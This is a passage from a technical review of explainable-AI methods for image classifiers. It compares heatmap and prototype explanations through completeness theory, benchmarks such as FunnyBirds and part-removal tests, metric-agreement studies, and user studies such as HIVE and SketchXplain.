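|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard B-cos | 4.7 | 24.1 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 91.9 |
| With BlurPool | 10.6 | 20.1 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 87.7 |
| With ASAP | 9.6 | 21.1 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 87.3 |

Smoothing more than doubled the IoU, probably because unbroken patches of heat fill a box better than a grid of dots does. But on RSNA a smaller share of the heat fell inside the boxes, and on VinBig the diagnosis got worse by more than 4 points. Smoothing makes the heatmaps cleaner, but it is less clear that it makes them better at locating disease, and an IoU of 10% is low in any case.

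### Complete concepts and complete contributions

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "complete" in this literature. Concepts are complete if some function, however complicated, can recover the network's output from their strengths. Contributions are complete if their sum plus a fixed baseline equals the output.

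The capped sum from earlier shows the difference. Its two activations fully determine the output, so they are complete as concepts. But removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each has a measured contribution of 0, and the contributions don't add up to the output.

The September 2026 framework covers any method that encodes activations as concepts and then decodes them. Let $f$ be the network's output and $f_A$ its output when the upper layers receive the decoded activations. Each error is a root mean square over a set of images, and three results relate these errors.

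The error in the output, $f$ against $f_A$, is at most the reconstruction error times a constant $L$, which measures how strongly the upper layers can amplify a change. Since $f_A$ is itself computed from the concepts, the best possible recovery of $f$ from them is at least as good:

$$\text{error of best recovery}\;\le\;\text{error of }f_A\;\le\;L\times\text{reconstruction error}$$

Perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees complete concepts.

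The error in the contributions has two sources. The contributions may not add up to $f_A$, and $f_A$ may differ from $f$. The total error is at most the sum of these two errors. If the decoder and the upper layers together form a weighted sum plus a constant, as they do in ICE, the first error is zero. Removing a concept, adding it to an empty representation, and multiplying its activation by the gradient then all give the same contributions.

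If the upper layers are curved, the three rules can disagree, as they do in the volleyball table. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on the first source in this case too, and the limit grows with the curvature and the size of the concept strengths. The proof applies only to smooth functions, so it does not cover the cap, which has a sharp corner, or B-cos layers, which have a corner at zero.

In tests on an ordinary ResNet-50, errors stayed within their limits, but the limits were often loose. The actual error in the output was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. With a nonlinear decoder, the limit on the error of the contributions was hundreds of times the actual error. With a linear decoder, the contributions of 5 to 50 concepts added up almost exactly to the rebuilt score, but that score differed from the network's own score by about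 6 points.

FaCT removes that gap by making $f_A$ the classifier. Its concepts are complete for that classifier because the upper layers receive only those concepts. Its contributions are complete because of the B-cos rule, which isn't one of the framework's three rules. But the gap remains when $f_A$ is compared with the original B-cos network, and the accuracy figures don't measure its size.

An explanation can be complete in both senses and still be uninformative, for example if it consists of a single concept that only restates the class score. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees don't cover what the concepts mean.

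## Experiments that compare several methods

Most of the results so far come from the people who built the method, and they usually also chose the data and the measure. The experiments in this section apply the same test to several methods. Some compare heatmaps with labelled parts of the image, and others remove parts to see whether the explanation predicted the effect. User studies test whether people can use the explanations. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

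### Overlap with the parts of birds and faces

In *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations*, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) compared VEBI, ProtoPNet and a topic-based method that learns a set of directions, called topics, in the final convolutional layer. They asked whether the heatmaps highlight things that people have names for. None of the methods in their *FICNN* survey guarantees this.

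For each photograph, the protocol merges the maps of a method's top few units into one heatmap and applies a threshold, which leaves a region $B_i$. It then computes the IoU of that region with the mask $M_{i,j}$ of every annotated part $j$, and the heatmap takes the name of the part with the highest value:

$$L(H_i)=\arg\max_j\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,M_{i,j})$$

To compare methods on one part, the protocol keeps only the overlaps above a minimum value. If $\mathrm{IoU}^z_j$ is the list of these for method $z$ and part $j$, the method's score is

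$$\mathrm{WAIoU}^z_j=\frac{\sum_p \mathrm{IoU}^z_j[p]}{\sum_{z'}\big|\mathrm{IoU}^{z'}_j\big|}$$

The denominator counts the entries in all the methods' lists combined. Suppose method A has 30 heatmaps that overlap sufficiently with wings, with an average IoU of 0.4, and method B has 10, with an average of 0.6. A scores 12/40, or 0.30, and B scores 6/40, or 0.15. A scores higher because it has more of these heatmaps, even though B's fit the wings more closely on average.

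Merging the maps lowers a method's score when the network uses two parts. For example, a heatmap that exactly covers a beak and an equally large patch of throat has an IoU of only 0.5 with each.

The test used VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50. Each was trained on CUB-70, a set of bird photographs from CUB, and again on a two-class task with faces from CelebAMask-HQ. ProtoPNet had 350 prototypes for the birds and 20 to 30 for the faces. The topic-based method had 300 topics for the birds and 20 for the faces, enough to classify about as accurately as the other networks.

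For the comparison, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas restricted VEBI to the last convolutional layer, like the other two methods, and visualized its filters with Grad-CAM instead of guided backpropagation, so that the heatmap measures the filters' influence on the prediction. They also say that they changed VEBI to look up its filters by the predicted label instead of the true one, but the VEBI paper, which Oramas co-wrote, already describes using the predicted label. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison.

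VEBI performed best on both data sets, including with DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 on birds and with VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on faces. ProtoPNet was competitive with it, while the topic-based method was competitive only on faces and did poorly on birds. One of VEBI's inventors co-wrote the protocol. The figures are best-case for all three methods because each ran at whichever of ten thresholds gave it the most overlap.

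The larger problem is that some of the heatmaps don't explain a prediction, and IoU doesn't measure whether they do. VEBI's heatmaps depend on the predicted class through both the regression weights and the gradient. The topic maps come from multiplying the layer's activations by the topics, so they only show where a topic occurs, like the overlay for the floppy-ear unit.

High overlap with a part therefore doesn't show that the network used the part. As noted earlier, a faithful heatmap may also mark the background. In the examples in Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas's supplement, the lowest-scoring bird heatmaps mark foliage, but an accurate heatmap of ProtoTree's green-leaf comparison would also mark foliage. Nauta and Seifert point out that a prototype can also be meaningful without matching any annotated part, for example if it represents a colour or a texture. Somani (2025), in *Rethinking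 Explainer Trust*, treats mismatch between heatmaps and object masks as something to expect and measure.

The protocol can establish only that a heatmap is readable, meaning that it marks a region with a name. The supplement also shows 14 faces for each network, with the three filters that the original, all-layer VEBI chose for each face. In every network, at least seven of the 14 faces have the same three filters. Their heatmaps still differ, but for these faces the list of filters adds almost no information beyond the label.

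### FunnyBirds: deleting a beak

To find out whether a part mattered, one can take it away. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, in *FunnyBirds* (2023), designed 50 species of cartoon bird for this purpose. Each has a neutral body with a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, chosen from a small stock of designs that allows 2,592 combinations. A program can delete the beak and render the same scene again. The fall in the class score then serves as a reference for how much the beak mattered. (ConEx's scores for marking bird parts came from this benchmark.)

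The 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts, so deleting a part produces a kind of image the network was trained on, whereas ConEx's blank patches do not. If several species share the remaining parts, the training target divides the probability equally among them.

The benchmark scores three properties from 0 to 1, including completeness and contrastivity. Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough to keep the label and deleting them changes it. Marking parts that don't matter lowers the score. Contrastivity is a scored version of the class-swap check. It uses two wrong species that share different parts with the bird in the picture, and tests whether the explanation for each species favours the parts belonging to that species.

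Correctness compares rankings. For each picture $n$, let $\rho_n$ be the rank correlation between the importance that the explanation gives the five parts and the fall in the class score when each part is deleted. For a heatmap, a part's importance is the total heat inside it. The score over $N$ pictures is

$$\text{correctness}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

Suppose the heatmap gives the order beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and the deletions give the order beak, tail, wings, eyes, feet. The correlation is then 0.9, and the picture scores 0.95. An explanation unrelated to the deletions would score 0.5 on average.

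Hesse and colleagues tested 24 pairs of network and explanation method on 500 pictures. Six of the methods work with any network and account for 18 of the pairs. The table gives the mean of the three properties. LIME and RISE both repeatedly hide parts of the picture and record how the output changes.

| Explanation | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
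| Integrated Gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In each of the other six pairs, the method is specific to a particular network or type of network. BagNet, which scores small patches separately and adds up the scores, had the highest mean of all, at 0.90. A version of LRP for transformers scored 0.86, a B-cos network scored 0.82, and X-DNN, a network without bias terms, scored 0.79. Attention rollout, which follows attention from layer to layer and can't distinguish between classes, scored 0.52, and ProtoPNet scored 0.48.

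The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method. Grad-CAM scores 0.20 higher on VGG-16 than on the transformer, and RISE does worse than input times gradient on ResNet-50 but much better on the other two networks. A new method that outperforms others on one network may therefore not outperform them on another.

Hesse and colleagues warn against comparing different types of explanation too closely. LIME, for example, scored about as well as Integrated Gradients on completeness. But it only marks regions as important or unimportant, so it apparently got nothing for the other two properties, which need graded scores.

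ProtoPNet's low score is better supported. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of the patches that it matched to prototypes. Only 510 touched the same body part as the prototype. The rest paired, for example, a wing with a beak or with no part at all. The patch in the test picture touched none of the bird's five parts in 26.3% of cases, and included four or five of them in 18.5%. These results quantify the earlier objections to prototype pictures, although ProtoPNet may behave differently on real birds.

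Every method was weak on correctness. Hesse and colleagues suggest that existing methods find the important areas but can't reliably measure how important each one is, or that a heatmap is too simple a summary of the network.

Part of the reason may be the reference itself, which deletes one part at a time and so assumes that the network handles the parts separately. When two parts each suffice for the label, deleting either one changes little, as in the capped sum of two units. This should happen often in FunnyBirds. Its 50 species use only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so many birds can be identified from fewer than five parts, and the network is trained to keep its answer in such cases. All five deletions may then have small effects, and their ranking would depend on minor differences that no explanation could be expected to get right.

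Even so, this benchmark tests an explanation much better than overlap does, because its reference comes from the network's behaviour. If the network ignores the beak, marking the beak doesn't improve a heatmap's score. The results apply to networks trained on cartoons, and Hesse and colleagues recommend combining the benchmark with tests on natural images.

### Removing parts of real birds

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) reports a similar test on CUB photographs. The test covers vision transformers that explain a label by parts of the image, including transformer versions of ProtoPNet. Attention moves information between patches, so the vector at the beak may hold evidence from the wing, which the network then attributes to the beak.

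They measured how much the networks depend on this leakage by encoding each explained region with all other patches removed from the sequence. The table shows accuracy for five of the six existing part-based networks they tested and for their own, IsoPartFormer. "Retrained" means they trained the last layers again with the regions isolated. The final column shows the rank correlation, across 200 test images, between the contribution the network assigns to a part and the effect of removing that part from the photograph.

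| Network | Accuracy | Regions isolated | Retrained | Claimed against actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 0.34 |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% | 0.94 |

(IsoPartFormer is isolated by design. Its first figure is for the same network with ordinary attention.)

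The contributions that existing networks assign to image parts poorly predict what happens when a part is removed. After Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part with a flat colour, its evidence in ProtoPNet remained at 83.7% of the original value on average, so most of that evidence must come from the rest of the photograph. The score sheet still adds up correctly, so this is the same weakness as the misplaced boxes in convolutional ProtoPNets, with attention as an additional cause.

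IsoPartFormer divides the bird into six parts, encodes each one separately and adds up terms for the parts and for pairs of parts. A part's own term can depend only on that part's pixels, so removing the part removes only its term and the terms for its pairs. This makes the correlation of 0.94 less surprising, but the result does confirm that the design works as intended. In a control comparison, the correlation was 0.90 with the parts isolated and only 0.31 when the same network used full attention, so the isolation is clearly the cause.

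SOP also encodes groups of patches separately, and only 1.7% of a group's evidence changed when the other groups were removed. Even with so little leakage, the contributions it assigned to groups had almost no relation to the effect of removing them.

IsoPartFormer crops the photograph to the bird and discards the background before classifying, so foliage can't be a reason for the label. The resulting explanations are tidy, but like FaCT's, they don't explain a classifier that is already in use. The network also needs about 9,100 billion operations per image, compared with 2,600 billion for an ordinary classifier with the same backbone. Most of the extra computation goes into finding the bird and its parts.

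### Whether automatic measures agree

Few networks have parts that can be removed, so most papers score heatmaps by hiding or revealing pixels. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) asked whether such measures agree on what makes a good heatmap. They applied eight methods to ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

The pointing game counts how often the heatmap's highest-valued pixel falls inside the box around the object. Average drop multiplies the photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the unimportant pixels, and measures what fraction of the class score is lost. Confidence increase counts how often this masking raises the score. ROAD removes the most important pixels and fills the gaps from their neighbours, so that the shape of the removed area gives the classifier less information. Among the explanation methods,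 AdaSISE uses the network's feature maps to hide parts of the picture, and TAME trains an attention module to produce heatmaps.

| Heatmap | Pointing game (higher is better) | Average drop (lower) | Confidence increase (higher) | ROAD (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSISE | 92.8% | 47.1% | 20.0% | 0.166 |
| RISE | 91.9% | 14.0% | 43.9% | 0.170 |
| SmoothGrad | 89.5% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 0.447 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.3% | 15.0% | 41.5% | 0.201 |
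| Occlusion | 83.7% | 94.8% | 2.7% | 0.238 |
| TAME | 83.3% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 0.206 |
| Integrated Gradients | 81.7% | 96.9% | 1.8% | 0.292 |
| LRP | 80.3% | 66.3% | 9.4% | 0.199 |

SmoothGrad ranks third in the pointing game but last on every other measure, while LRP ranks last in the pointing game and third on ROAD. Across the eight methods, the rank correlation is 0.31 between the pointing game and average drop, 0.38 between the pointing game and ROAD, and 0.74 between average drop and ROAD. Eight methods are too few for precise figures, but a method chosen for its score on one measure could easily do poorly on another.

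Average drop and confidence increase rank the methods identically, but this agreement is weak evidence for the ranking because both measures compare the same darkened picture with the original. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that some of the measures are inconsistent with one another and that heatmap properties such as sparsity can strongly affect the scores, which fits the table. Multiplying a photograph by a heatmap of scattered bright pixels turns nearly the whole photograph black, so the class score falls sharply even if every bright pixel is in the right place. By contrast, Grad-CAM and RISE produce broad blobs that leave the object visible.

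Deletion and insertion scores therefore partly measure the heatmap's texture. They are most informative when the heatmaps being compared have the same form, as in the comparisons between FaCT's ways of ranking one set of concepts.

### HIVE: telling right predictions from wrong ones

None of these measures involves a person. FaCT's volunteers rated how well they understood a concept, but people can wrongly believe they understand something. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) scored people's answers instead. Its 19 studies covered Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and each study had 50 participants recruited online.

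In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the predicted class and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and tried to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the class names to keep participants from relying on what they already knew about birds. The table shows the results on CUB.

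| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked, network right | Correct class picked, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

Participants believed most predictions that came with an explanation, including most of the wrong ones. When the network was right, Grad-CAM did best in the distinction task, but when the network was wrong, participants performed close to chance.

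This finding is a serious concern for anyone who hopes that explanations will help users catch mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about whether the explanations are faithful. If a network mistakes one sparrow for another because their wing bars match, a faithful explanation shows the matching wing bars, and a person who isn't a bird expert has good reason to be convinced.

For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also had to say which of the four classes the network had predicted, a question closer to explanation itself. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap has the largest sum, so its red and blue heatmaps contained the answer. Participants identified it 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, probably because the heatmaps for the top few classes look too much alike. BagNet had the best score in FunnyBirds, but there a program read the exact heatmap values,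 which people don't do.

In HIVE, participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching patch. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree, so the decision tree itself wasn't the obstacle.

Pilot studies showed that a full ProtoTree overwhelmed people, so participants judged only the last two branching points. The study also removed the weights and most other technical detail from ProtoPNet's score sheet. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that an earlier human study, apparently this one, covered only two prototype methods and a single data set, and judged prototypes by bird species that its participants may not have known. The first objection is fair. The second matters less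 for comparing methods, because the same limitation applied to both, but an ornithologist might find a wing-bar prototype more useful than an online worker does.

Kim and colleagues compared people's answers with automatic scores for Grad-CAM's heatmaps, including the pointing game and IoU. Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap located the object. They still valued explanations, and wanted a network to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before giving them up for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving.

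### Learning to predict the network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark that tested CRAFT on huskies, leaves and foxes. Participants no longer see explanations when they predict the labels, so they can't get the label directly from the explanation, as they might in HIVE. Colin and colleagues also criticise HIVE for simplifying some methods, because a fair comparison should count how hard an explanation is to read.

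They gathered data from 1,150 people, of whom about 240 per task passed the screening. One group saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions, computed without the classifier, to test whether having something extra to look at helps by itself. The table adds scores for the control and four heatmap methods to the utility scores given earlier. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

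| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant benefit on the huskies, where the classifier relied on the background. The methods with a significant benefit on the leaves were SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, which had been among the least useful on the huskies. No method helped on the foxes. For that task, the researchers had picked two classes that the network often confuses and shown equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so prior knowledge of foxes didn't help either.

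Colin and colleagues also checked whether more faithful heatmaps were more useful. They measured faithfulness by deletion and found a weak relationship with usefulness that was, if anything, negative. On both tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods scored among the most faithful. Because a deletion score depends so much on the form of the heatmap, this is better evidence against the score than against faithfulness. A false explanation could teach someone how a classifier works only by luck. But a better deletion score is no reason to expect that users will benefit.

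They attribute the result for the foxes to the limitation that CRP was meant to address, which is that heatmaps show where the important features are but not what they are. Two foxes have the same ears in the same place, and a bright patch on the ear doesn't show whether its shape or its colour mattered. In support of this account, they found that explanations helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

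CRAFT tested this account with concepts meant to supply the missing "what", but people who saw its explanations did no better on the foxes. Either the concepts weren't specific enough to separate the two species, or the network's mistakes on this pair don't follow a rule anyone could learn from 15 pictures. The second seems quite likely, and would mean that this task can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

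### Two user tests from 2026

IsoPartFormer's claimed contributions match the effects of removal much better than its rivals' do, which makes it a useful test of whether that kind of faithfulness helps people. Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot with 33 participants, who each did three trials of HIVE's two tasks for every method.

| Explanation | Correct class picked | Network's prediction picked | Right and wrong predictions told apart |
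|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | – |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |

(The last column averages the success rates for right and wrong predictions, so guessing gives 50%.)

Participants most often anticipated the network's prediction with IsoPartFormer, and this is the task where a faithful explanation should help most. When they had to pick the correct class, its lead over Grad-CAM (p = 0.81) and ProtoViT (p = 0.65) could easily be due to chance. Grad-CAM was better than IsoPartFormer at helping participants spot wrong predictions. With PDiscoFormer, participants accepted about three-quarters of predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong, as HIVE's participants had tended to do four years earlier. The pilot collected 99 answers per method in each task, which is too few to settle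 much, and a larger study is under way.

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, start from the same criticism as Colin and colleagues, that a heatmap marks a region without identifying what is there. Their system uses a line sketch to show what is there. For a face that the classifier labels "surprised", it predicts concepts such as raised eyebrows and a dropped jaw, locates them in the photograph, and keeps the lines that belong to them.

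In user studies on facial expressions, people interpreted the sketches more quickly than heatmaps or simple drawings. One of these studies tested whether participants could recall the relevant concepts and infer the predicted label within a time limit. In another evaluation, which used photographs of skin lesions, the sketches showed symptoms more coherently and helped lay people more in making a diagnosis.

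The sketches seem to communicate well in these studies, but the studies don't test whether the strokes show what the classifier used. The program adjusts the strokes until CLIP rates the sketch as close to both the photograph and the predicted label. A sketch for "surprised" is therefore drawn partly to look surprised, and people who infer the label from it may be reading what the program put in. The SketchXplain paper acknowledges that the drawing step goes beyond the original classifier and calls the result a rationalisation. A further study could show participants sketches steered towards a label that the classifier didn't predict. If participants read those just as quickly and found them just as convincing, the speed would come from the drawing and not from any insight into the classifier.
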